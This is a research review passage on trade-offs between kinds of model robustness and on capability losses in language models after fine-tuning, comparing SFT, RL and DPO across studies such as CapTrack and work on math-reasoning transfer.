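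Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. In their model, the pictures of two classes form two round clouds of points, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary midway between their centres. Its probit accuracy is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's standard deviation. A shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the standard deviation by γ, and pushes the centres in a random direction. The first two changes multiply every classifier's probit accuracy by α/γ, so all classifiers fall on one line. The random push has little effect because, in a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to any given boundary. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy drops to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% drops to 75.8%.

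The argument fails if an adversary who knows the classifier picks the direction of the push. The line is therefore compatible with the finding that equally accurate classifiers can differ greatly in adversarial robustness.

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. One is Camelyon17, where a classifier looks for tumours in tissue slides from a hospital it has not seen. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Another is a different split of the wildlife pictures, and a third is random noise added independently to every pixel of CIFAR-10 images, where R² was 0.44. When the noise was correlated between pixels in the same way as real pictures, R² rose to 0.93, as their theoretical model had predicted.

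### A test set that reverses the line

Even when accuracy on changed data rises in line with accuracy on the original data, a better model won't necessarily do better on every picture. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) tracked how predictions on individual pictures changed as classifiers improved. One picture shows a Dalmatian with a football. Only the more accurate classifiers detected the ball, which made them less likely to choose the correct label.

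They built a test set called CIFAR-10-Neg from the CINIC-10 test pictures. To exclude wrong or ambiguous labels, they kept only pictures that a version of CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures with captions, classified correctly. They then trained several networks on CIFAR-10, measured how far accuracy on each picture fell as overall accuracy rose, and took the 100 pictures from each of the ten classes on which it fell most. As networks improved from 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on these 1,000 pictures fell by about 20 points. Networks of a design not used to select the pictures showed the same pattern.

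CINIC-10 as a whole follows the line with an R² of 0.991, so a dataset can follow the line closely and still contain a group of pictures that reverses the trend. CIFAR-10-Neg doesn't show how common such pictures are, because Kaplun and colleagues chose its pictures for this property.

Pretrained networks did better on CIFAR-10-Neg as they got better on CIFAR-10, but the way the test set was built weakens this as evidence for pretraining. The fully fine-tuned CLIP model scores 100% because CLIP was used to filter the test set, keeping only pictures it classified correctly. The other networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which supplied some of the pictures in CINIC-10, the source of the test set, so they may have seen some of the test pictures before.

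### Wrong labels and misleading clues

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which the correlation can turn negative across a whole test set. The proof is for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. A few signal features determine the correct label. The shift changes only the remaining features, called nuisance features.

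The classifier fails after the shift if it gives the nuisance features substantial weight, the shift tends to move those features against their weights, and the original score is low enough for this movement to change the answer. For example, suppose an input has a score of 1, each nuisance feature in use has a weight of 0.1, and the shift lowers each of them by 0.25 on average. With 20 nuisance features, the score falls by 0.5 and the answer stays the same. With 100, it falls by 2.5 and the answer changes.

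Sanyal and colleagues prove that the probability of an error on such an input is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here k is the number of nuisance features in use, τ and M are their smallest and largest weights, γ is the average push against them, C is the highest score, and σ measures how much the push varies. If σ is 0.5 and C is 1, the guaranteed error rate in the example is 22% with 50 nuisance features and 99% with 100.

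Wrong labels in the training data can create these conditions. A classifier can't use signal features to fit a wrong label, so if it fits every training example, it has to memorise the errors with nuisance features. A larger dataset with the same error rate contains more errors to memorise. In a simulation with 300 features and 20% of labels flipped, adding training data raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

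That simulation is a harsh test, because Sanyal and colleagues pushed each nuisance feature against the weight the trained classifier gave it. This is the tailored shift for which Miller and colleagues' argument fails. As Sanyal and colleagues turned the shift away from this direction, the correlation gradually became positive again.

Their experiment with coloured digits uses the same shift for every network. It has four steps:

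1. Take the handwritten digits of MNIST, label each one "below 5" or "5 and above", and flip a chosen share of the labels.
2. Colour the digits so that colour goes with the label in 35% of one group of training pictures and 70% of another.
3. Train networks of many different widths until they make no errors on the training pictures, wrong labels included.
4. Test them on new pictures with correct labels, where colour goes with the label in only 10%.

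Networks that did better on the training distribution also did better on the new one when few labels were flipped, but did worse on it when many were flipped.

Memorisation may be only part of the reason. Colour seems to follow the recorded label, even when that label is wrong. As more labels are wrong, a digit's shape becomes a worse guide to its recorded label, so colour becomes a relatively better one. A network that relied on colour could then do better on familiar pictures but worse when the colours change, without memorising anything.

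Sanyal and colleagues' experiment with satellite photos separates the causes better. They trained about 400 networks on photos in which the region usually indicated the label. For noisy training, they added label errors with a probability of 0.5, which is an extreme rate. The correlation was negative for networks that fitted every training label, including the errors. It was positive for networks trained on correct labels, and more weakly positive for networks that learned from the noisy labels without fitting all of them. Without the link between region and label, noisy training left almost no correlation. The reversal on this task therefore required both that misleading link and memorised errors.

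### Are the benchmarks well chosen?

Researchers call a misleading clue of this kind a spurious correlation. The line may hold on many benchmarks because their shifts leave spurious correlations in place. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a model trained mostly on pictures of cows on pasture and camels on sand may come to treat any animal on grass as a cow. Testing it on cows in another country's pastures wouldn't expose the mistake. The test needs pictures in which the link between grass and cows is weaker or reversed.

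Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, examined leading benchmarks and found that most still show the positive line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. They conclude that these benchmarks are unsuited to measuring reliance on spurious correlations. This is a reasonable objection to that use, but the benchmarks may still represent the shifts a classifier will usually encounter. Researchers who keep only the benchmarks without the line also can't cite them as evidence that the line is rare.

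Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for reversals inside the existing benchmarks. They wrote a program that searches the shifted test data for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse, then checked each subset on models that the search had not used. The table gives the largest subset they report with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

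| Benchmark | Models | Shifted test items | Share in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 77% |
| Toxic comments (text) | 710 | 52,823 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 41% |
| VLCS, everyday objects | 4,200 | 2,656 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 2,980 | 6,122 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 2,804 | 3,929 | 6% |

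For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full test set and −0.60 in the subset. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets, so small sample size doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal was weaker but still present when the search and the check used different families of networks.

These correlations show the direction of a change but not its size. If better models lost one point on 77% of the X-rays, they would need to gain more than 3.3 points on the other 23% for their overall accuracy to rise. Since overall accuracy tends to rise, the losses on the 77% are probably small compared with the gains on the other 23%.

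Some of the selected items may also have wrong labels. A better model matches a wrong label less often, so mislabelled items alone can produce a negative correlation. Kaplun and colleagues filtered their items for this reason. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the items models most often get wrong show a correlation near zero. But nearly every model fails on those items, so they may not include mislabelled pictures that weak models get "right" by luck. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain 77% of the X-rays, but they could matter more for the small subsets.

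Salaudeen and colleagues didn't find the reversal in general vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text, when they tested them without further training. The models' correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected subsets of five benchmarks. The researchers don't count this as robustness, because the models may have trained on both the familiar and the shifted pictures, or on neither.

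Spurious correlations also make it harder to predict a model's accuracy on new data. When models' accuracies on the original and shifted data fall along a line, testers can estimate accuracy on unlabelled shifted data from how often pairs of models agree. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that a spurious correlation bends this line into a moon shape, and that agreement between models is then higher than their accuracy, so the estimate would be too high. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that existing prediction methods failed on datasets whose subgroups had strong spurious correlations. On single classes of PACS, which lacked this problem, five methods had average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

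### Noise against fog

Conflicts are easier to find when researchers train a classifier against one particular kind of change. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) that adversarial training and training on pictures with added random noise both made classifiers more robust to noise but less robust to fog and changes in contrast.

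They attribute this to how quickly each change varies across the picture. Noise differs from one pixel to the next, whereas fog and contrast alter large areas together. A classifier can resist noise by ignoring fine detail and relying on broad patterns of light and dark. Averaging four neighbouring pixels, for instance, halves the standard deviation of independent noise. But fog that brightens all four pixels by 0.1 also brightens their average by 0.1, and the classifier has lost fine detail that could have helped it classify the foggy picture.

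The conflict comes partly from narrow training. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment, which applies a varied mix of alterations to the training pictures, worked well across a standard set of corruptions. However, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) cites a 2020 study which found that even broad robustness to artificial changes doesn't guarantee robustness to natural shifts.

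### Two adversaries with different limits

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that robustness to different adversaries can conflict no matter how a classifier is trained. This conflict arises, for example, in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones.

One adversary, the same as before, can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is enough to reverse the average of the weak features. The other has an ℓ1 limit of 2, meaning that the sizes of its changes can add up to at most 2. It can turn the strong feature from 1 to −1 but can move the average of the weak features by only 0.0002.

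| Classifier relies on | Accuracy when every feature may change by 0.06 | Accuracy when changes may total 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 0% |
| Average of weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% |

No other classifier can do well against both adversaries. After the first adversary reverses a positive example's weak features, its strong feature usually points to "positive" and its weak features to "negative". A negative example looks the same after the second adversary reverses its strong feature. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart, yet they need opposite answers, so its two robust accuracies can't average more than 50%.

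Tramèr and Boneh found similar conflicts in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. No network they trained against several attacks was as robust as networks trained against each attack separately. On MNIST, training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together gave only about 50% robust accuracy. They traced this to gradient masking, where the network becomes hard for the training procedure to attack without becoming robust. The figure is therefore not a limit on what better training could achieve.

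### Ignoring changes that matter

Training a classifier to ignore small changes can make it miss changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered pictures slightly, but enough to change the correct answer for human viewers. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples often kept their old answer, and did so more often than ordinary classifiers.

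The distances that Yang and colleagues measured, given in the previous section, show how this can arise. In MNIST's training set, the closest two digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, so a picture halfway between them is about 0.37 from each. An adversary that may change each pixel by up to 0.4 can turn either digit into that picture. The classifier can give the picture only one label, so it must fail on one of the two digits and cannot reach perfect robust accuracy.

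Tests of robust accuracy can't detect excessive invariance, because they score every permitted change against the original label. If a permitted change turns a 3 into an 8, a classifier that still outputs "3" is scored as robust. Tramèr and colleagues argue that standard datasets encourage excessive invariance by containing features that predict the label and persist under changes large enough to alter the correct label. A classifier that relies on such a feature can have excellent standard and robust accuracy and still miss the change from 3 to 8.

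### A newer test with misleading clues

These three studies of competing kinds of robustness used image classifiers from 2019 and 2020, but *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a related loss in vision-language models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on examples with spurious correlations. They varied the share of these examples from 0% to 100%, filling the rest of the training set with random examples from the same source benchmarks. They tested the models on types of spurious correlation left out of training.

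As the share of examples with spurious correlations rose, both models did better on new types of spurious correlation, so robustness to some misleading clues carried over to others. But both models did worse on ordinary examples. The paper suggests that they may have learned shortcuts that work only when a clue is misleading. However, each added example with a spurious correlation replaced a randomly chosen one, so the models also saw fewer ordinary examples. The decline could come from the shortcuts, the reduced practice, or both, and separating these explanations would require keeping the number of ordinary examples fixed.

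## Which gains in language models have cost other capabilities?

Developers usually train a language model for something more specific than robustness, such as better mathematics, legal knowledge or a consistent set of values. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested what else changed in models trained for one such gain. Some found large losses and others found none. The training method often affected the result more than the subject of the training did.

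### Mathematics in released models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 freely downloadable reasoning models on twelve tests. Four tests cover mathematics, four cover other kinds of reasoning, such as programming and planning, and four cover tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

To summarise how far a gain in mathematics carries over, they define a transferability index:

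relative change = (score after − score before) / score before

index = 100 × average relative change on the other tests / average relative change on the maths tests

An index of 50 means that the other scores rose half as much as the maths scores, in relative terms. A negative index means that the other scores fell while the maths scores rose. Huan and colleagues calculate the index separately for the other reasoning tests and for the tests that need little reasoning.

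Models trained with RL consistently had a higher index than models trained with SFT, whatever their size or family. SFT models often had a negative index on the tests that need little reasoning. According to the paper's abstract, most models that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains, but according to its introduction, only some did.

As with other comparisons of released models, the training method may not have caused the difference, because the developers also used different starting models, questions and amounts of training.

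### The same questions, taught in different ways

Huan and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights that had received only pre-training, on the same 47,000 or so maths problems.

Huan and colleagues trained two copies by SFT on answers from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only answers with a correct final result. One copy was trained on answers with long written reasoning, and the other on answers produced with the larger model's reasoning mode switched off. They trained a third copy by RL, with a reward for each correct final result.

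| Test | Before | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exam questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
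| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Both SFT models got worse on six of the eight tests outside mathematics. The RL model improved on all eight, although by less than a point on IFEval, and it also gained the most in mathematics.

Even in mathematics, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did not improve every score. On OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems, the score fell from 27.9 to 25.0 after SFT with long reasoning and to 22.7 after SFT without it. Reinforcement learning raised it to 33.8.

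Some of these changes are too large to reflect ability alone. HaluEval questions normally take a yes or no answer, so guessing would score about 50%. The SFT models scored 2.3% and 3.3%, which suggests that they rarely gave an answer in an accepted form. The same may be true of CoQA, where the expected answers are short.

The same caution applies to the gains. All three kinds of training raised the planning score from about 11% to between 65% and 70%. Training on maths problems is unlikely to have improved planning itself so much in all three cases. The starting model had no post-training, so it may have been able to work out many of the answers but not presented them in the required format. Stojanovski and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their puzzle experiments.

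### What the transferability index hides

A weakness of the index is that it divides the loss by the gain in mathematics, so a model that loses less can score worse. On the tests that need little reasoning, the SFT model trained with long reasoning lost 65% of its score on average, and the other SFT model lost 45%. But the first gained 157% in mathematics and the second only 18%, so their indices are −41 and −250, and the second appears six times worse.

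Relative changes also give too much weight to tests on which the model started badly. In the model trained with long reasoning, the planning score rose by 541%, while the other three reasoning scores together changed by almost nothing on average (−0.8%). For the RL model, those three rose by 26% on average. The planning test overwhelms this difference. Applying the formula to the published scores gives an index of 86 for SFT with long reasoning and 84 for RL, which suggests that both transferred equally well. (Huan and colleagues print 68.6 and 79.6, which don't follow from their scores, although their indices for the tests that need little reasoning do.)

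The sign of the index is still useful because it depends only on whether the other scores rose or fell on average when mathematics improved. The index's size is a poor basis for ranking models, and the individual scores are more informative.

### Whose answers the model learns from

The experiment compares SFT with RL, but the RL models learned from their own answers (on-policy training), while the SFT models learned from answers produced by someone or something else (off-policy training). Either the training method or the source of the answers could therefore explain the result.

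The ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* revises the conclusion accordingly. Its abstract identifies on-policy training as the key to transfer in both RL and supervised learning. If that is right, a developer could keep SFT and change only the source of the training answers.

The favourable result for RL also depends on what Huan and colleagues tested. None of their eight tests outside mathematics used a judge to rate open-ended replies, and the Tülu model of Pyatkin and colleagues lost 12 points on that kind of test after RL.

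### Is long reasoning itself the problem?

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested such models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion weights. They report that learning to reason this way notably reduced the models' helpfulness and their tendency to avoid harmful replies, and made them more expensive to run.

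These drawbacks shrank when a model reasoned less, skipped its reasoning or worked from a summary of it. Those modes don't retrain the model, so at least part of the loss must come from how it answers when it reasons at length, rather than from training having erased abilities.

Only one of the two SFT models in Huan and colleagues' experiment imitated long reasoning, so comparing them can help separate the effect of long reasoning from the effect of imitation. Their IFEval scores fell by almost the same amount, to 42.3 and 41.4, so long reasoning was not necessary for the loss in instruction following. The RL model kept its IFEval score while making the largest gain in mathematics, which shows that better reasoning didn't have to make instruction following worse.

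On the test of common sense about time, by contrast, the model that imitated long reasoning fell from 67.7 to 38.2, while the other SFT model stayed at 66.1. Here the long reasoning does seem to have caused the drop. It may have led the model to overthink easy questions. In one example from Huan and colleagues, a user asked for a short resignation email, and the model trained on long reasoning produced a string of hesitations. "Wait" and "Hmm" were among the words it had become more likely to use. The RL model's choice of words had hardly changed.

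Many open reasoning models of the size Zhao and colleagues tested learned by imitating a larger model's written reasoning. If the ones they tested did too, some of the decline they found may come from imitation, and that part would not affect a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning.

### Law and medicine

Companies often take a finished model and train it further for their own field. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion weights. They trained each model on a mixture of general and legal data, and separately on a mixture of general and medical data.

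They built CapTrack mostly from 28 existing benchmarks, which they divided into three groups:

- what the model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in other languages;
- what it does by default, such as how much it writes and which requests it refuses;
- how it carries out a task, such as following instructions, using tools and keeping track of a conversation.

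The division separates lost abilities from changed defaults, a distinction missing from the complaints about GPT-5.2. Thede and colleagues report every result as a percentage change from the model's original score, so a change of −16.4% would take a score of 70 down to 58.5.

That figure comes from Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest model tested, after training on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, so a developer who relied on these two popular tests would have concluded that the training did no harm. But its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%, as measured by maths problems in ten languages and questions about texts in six.

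It isn't clear what the model gained from training on legal data. Its score on LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, changed by between −0.8% and +0.1%, depending on the training method. The training may have taught it things that LegalBench doesn't measure, but the paper reports no measured improvement in law, so the result doesn't show that gaining legal skill caused the loss of the other capability.

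### Which capabilities fell, and in which models

SFT did much more damage to Llama and Gemma than to Qwen. The table gives each family's average changes after SFT on legal data, for capabilities where the paper's text gives a figure for all three.

| Capability | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Covering the relevant information | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
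| Length of replies | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

In multilingual tests, Llama's scores fell by as much as 29.4% and Qwen also did badly, while Gemma was largely unaffected. On tests of knowledge and skills, Gemma's scores fell by 11.3%, mainly in mathematics and code, while Qwen's were stable. Larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones, except when they had to cite sources.

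CapTrack tracks 19 capabilities and tendencies. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, at least 13 of them fell by more than 5% in at least one of the three model families. The damage to any single model was narrower than this count suggests, because a drop in one family was enough to be counted. The count also includes shorter replies and fewer lists, which some users would welcome. Thede and colleagues point out that models whose default behaviour changed a lot often kept their abilities when prompted appropriately.

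All the models tested lost little of their ability to understand a supplied text and avoid unsupported claims, whichever method was used. Their ability to find information in very long documents was also mostly stable.

To check whether the legal content caused these losses, Thede and colleagues ran an approximate control on their medium-sized models, replacing the legal mixture with the same amount of general instruction data from the Tülu 3 collection. Some capabilities suffered less and others more, with no consistent advantage for the general data. The legal content was therefore probably not the main cause of the losses. Further training on new examples of any kind seems to carry a similar risk.

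### SFT against preference optimisation

Thede and colleagues trained each model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by direct preference optimisation (DPO), and by SFT followed by DPO. DPO trains a model on preferences while discouraging it from moving far from its original behaviour. The average change was −12.66% after SFT and −2.43% after DPO.

In these main runs, the methods used different amounts of data, and SFT adjusted the weights in larger steps. Thede and colleagues therefore repeated DPO with the number of examples, the share of professional data, the step size and the batch size matched to SFT. The average loss was then 2.71%, so those differences explain very little of the gap.

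Averaged over the seven models, LegalBench scores rose by 4.3% after DPO and by 2.3% after SFT. These results don't support the explanation that DPO does less harm because it teaches the models less.

The medical results are more mixed. SFT raised all seven models' scores on a test of identifying the kind of causal relationship a medical text describes, whereas DPO lowered two models' scores. Another language model compared replies to patients' questions from before and after training, and chose the later reply in only 9% to 42% of cases for SFT but 69% to 89% for DPO. However, the DPO models had an advantage in this comparison because they had been trained on preferences about the same kind of reply. The SFT models may also have done badly because their replies had become shorter, as language models used as judges often favour longer replies.

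Supervised fine-tuning on medical data made the models better at classifying medical statements but, according to this judge, worse at advising patients. A developer could report either result as the effect of medical training.

DPO also worsened some capabilities. Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%, performance in other languages fell by about 9%, and Qwen models got 5.3% worse at using tools.

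DPO also complicates the explanation in the later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. Thede and colleagues used DPO with fixed pairs of answers, not answers the models wrote during training. Learning from its own answers may protect a model's other capabilities, but something else must protect them too.

In a smaller experiment, they trained three medium-sized models by RL, using about 41,000 legal examples and a second model that scored the answers. The average loss was about 4%, close to that of DPO. Llama lost more than this in following instructions and in producing output in the required format. So RL isn't always harmless, even though the RL model of Huan and colleagues lost nothing on their tests. The two experiments differ in many ways, including how they scored answers. Huan and colleagues checked whether maths results were correct, whereas a scoring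 model can reward habits that have little to do with quality.

### Few losses predict one another

Scores on different tests usually rise together across models, but the appendix to CapTrack shows that the changes caused by training are only weakly correlated for most pairs of capabilities. Thede and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between changes in every pair of capabilities across models, professions and training methods. The median absolute correlation was 0.21, with 67% of pairs below 0.3, 28% moderate and 5% high.

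Two tests with a correlation of 0.21 have an ED of 1.92, while two typical MMLU-Pro subjects have an ED of only 1.05. So a developer who finds that training preserved one capability learns little about most of the others, and each further category of tests is more useful for detecting losses than one would expect from a leaderboard.

Noise may make the changes look more independent than they are. Seven models, two professions and three training configurations give only 42 combinations, and random error in small changes weakens the correlations between them. With 42 data points, even unrelated measurements would have a median absolute correlation of about 0.1. The true correlations could be somewhat stronger than 0.21, but measurement error would have to be very large to hide correlations like those on the leaderboards.

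Reply length, use of formatting and performance in longer conversations changed together, perhaps because a model that learns to write briefly does so everywhere. Thede and colleagues also found that averaging all the scores hid large changes in particular groups.

### When refusing counts as a loss

A good assistant should sometimes decline to answer, so whether declining more or less often is a loss depends on the question. Thede and colleagues took prompts that end with a question about a long text and removed the question by cutting off the last 100 tokens (word fragments). They then used a language model to judge how often each model tried to respond instead of refusing.

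After SFT on legal data, this rate fell by 17.5% for Llama and 54.9% for Gemma. CapTrack classes a fall of more than 20% as catastrophic. But a refusal doesn't seem like a bad response to a prompt that contains no question. The most helpful reply would point out that the question is missing, and according to the appendix, recognising this is the right behaviour. A model that invents a question and answers it may still count as willing to respond.

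Thede and colleagues acknowledge that more refusals may reflect a more cautious default. The change could even be an improvement for a law firm that wants a model to stop when information is missing. To settle this, the test would need to distinguish between asking for the missing question, inventing an answer and flatly refusing.

### Training a model to favour one set of values

Some training aims to change how a model behaves rather than what it knows. For example, a developer may want a model to reflect certain values by default but express other views when a user asks. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether a model can learn such a default and still depart from it when asked.

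The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, and the questions cover six pairs of these values, for example individual choice and duty to a group. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 with supervised fine-tuning, using a separate copy for each side of each pair, which made twelve runs per model. They then tested the copies on questions left out of training, including all questions about work and family.

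The study measured each model's default, steerability and recognition. The default is the side the model chooses when nobody specifies a view. Steerability is the share of questions on which it takes each side when told to, so a model that ignores instructions and always chooses the same side has a steerability of zero. Recognition is the share of questions on which it can identify the answer that fits each side.

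The table gives the results for Llama-3.1. In the last column, the researchers had trained the model further on recognition questions alone.

| Measure | Before | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answer for either side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The model learned its new default completely, but when given two answers and asked to choose the one for the other side, it almost never did. Its ability to follow such requests fell just as much on questions about work and family, which it had not been trained on.

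The loss was much smaller when the model wrote its own answers. A language model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 means full agreement with the requested view and 4 is neutral. The average rating for requests to take the untrained side fell from 6.28 to 5.12 after training. The trained model still leaned towards the requested view when writing freely, even though it almost never chose that view from a list. All of its training had used multiple-choice questions, and much of the damage seems tied to that format. Requests for the trained side still worked as well as before.

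The quick recovery also suggests that SFT hadn't erased the model's understanding of the other side. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition questions were worded similarly to the requests and may have taught the model how to respond to them. In one of the twelve runs, the recovery also weakened the trained default, and the model still favoured the trained side on only 35% of questions.

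They suggest that steerability and recognition are closely linked, since both fell and recovered together. Their own smaller experiment with political survey questions doesn't fit this well. It contrasted the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. After SFT, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. At least in this case, the drop in steerability wasn't caused by the model getting worse at telling the two views apart.

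RL also reduced steerability. In written answers, Llama-3.1 averaged between 4.3 and 5.5 for following requests after RL, counting both sides, compared with 5.85 after SFT. This may not be a real counterexample to the advantage of RL in mathematics, because the model never wrote its own answers during training in these runs. The researchers calculated the reward directly from the probabilities it gave to the two supplied answers. The averages also exclude malformed answers, which made up about a third of the written answers in the later test with some settings.

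The DPO results show most clearly that a model can have a strong default without losing much steerability. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with four settings that differed in how far they let it move from its original behaviour. The model chose the trained side almost every time under all four. Steerability and recognition stayed above 80% under the tightest setting but fell below 25% under the loosest, which made the default almost no stronger. Each setting had only one run per value and side, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

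## When is a measured loss a real loss?

A test score can drop after training even though the model's abilities haven't changed. The drop may be due to chance, the model may give correct answers in a form that the grader rejects, or the tester may have measured a model partway through its training. Each of these could explain some of the losses in the previous section.

### How large a fall could be chance

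Suppose a model answers the same 500 questions before and after further training. Afterwards it fails 30 questions that it used to get right and passes 20 that it used to get wrong. Its score falls by 10 questions, or 2 percentage points.

The standard error is the typical amount by which this result would vary if the tester drew new sets of 500 similar questions. Because both models answered the same questions, only the ones whose result changed contribute much to it:

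standard error = √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n = √(30 + 20 − 10²/500) / 500 = 0.014, or 1.4 points

The 95% range for the change extends about two standard errors either way, from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 0.8, so the fall could be noise. A tester who knew only the two scores, say 70% and 68%, would have to treat them as independent, which gives a standard error of 2.9 points rather than about 1.4.

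With 5,000 questions and the same proportions, the model would lose 300 correct answers and gain 200. The net fall would still be 2 points, but the standard error would shrink to 0.45 points, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

The model also lost 6% of the items in both cases. That is more than the 2 points, but it can include losses that happen by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and even an unchanged model gives different answers from one run to the next. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 100 questions out of 500, and always gets the same result on the rest. On average, a second run will fail 25 questions that the first passed and pass 25 that the first failed. Running the old model twice shows how many changes to expect without any training.

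Testing many capabilities also produces false alarms. If a developer checks 52 metrics at the 5% level and nothing has really changed, an average of 2.6 will still show a significant change, and about half of those will be losses. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 93%. A simple precaution is to divide the 5% by 52, which means ignoring any change smaller than about 3.3 standard errors. The fall on 5,000 questions was 4.5 standard errors, so it would still count as significant.

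### Counting what the model lost and gained

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) argue that net scores measure lost knowledge poorly, because learning the name of one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They count the items that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right, for nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 groups of questions, with at least three runs each.

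Most of these questions are multiple choice, so some changes are only lucky guesses that came or went. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there should be one lucky one, so

share of lucky guesses = share of wrong answers / (k − 1)

On a four-option multiple-choice test with a score of 80%, about 6.7% of the answers are lucky guesses. The paper's correction is this figure multiplied by the share of wrong answers after training, and it is subtracted from the share of items lost. If the score falls to 70%, the correction is 6.7% × 30%, or 2%, and a raw loss of 10% becomes 8%. (The paper gives "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The correction for gains is the same size, so the net change is normally unaffected.

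This correction is probably too small. A model that guessed an answer before training and still guesses afterwards has a 75% chance of being wrong, not 30%. If a model's accuracy stayed at 80% and it made new guesses each time, it would lose 5% of the items by chance, and the formula would remove only 1.3%.

In practice, models may repeat their guesses, which reduces the noise. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that further RL seems to have barely changed, had a corrected loss of 1.3% and a gain of 1.4%. Harmon and colleagues also tried a stricter count that required two runs to agree, and found the same overall trends.

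The table gives the corrected results for models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Instruction tuning is post-training that teaches a model to respond to users' requests.

| Training | Model | Items lost | Items gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pre-training, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| More pre-training, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 8.2% | 11.0% |
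| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning, straight after pre-training | R1-Distill-Qwen | 8.7% | 14.3% |
| Reasoning, after instruction tuning, little data | s1.1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
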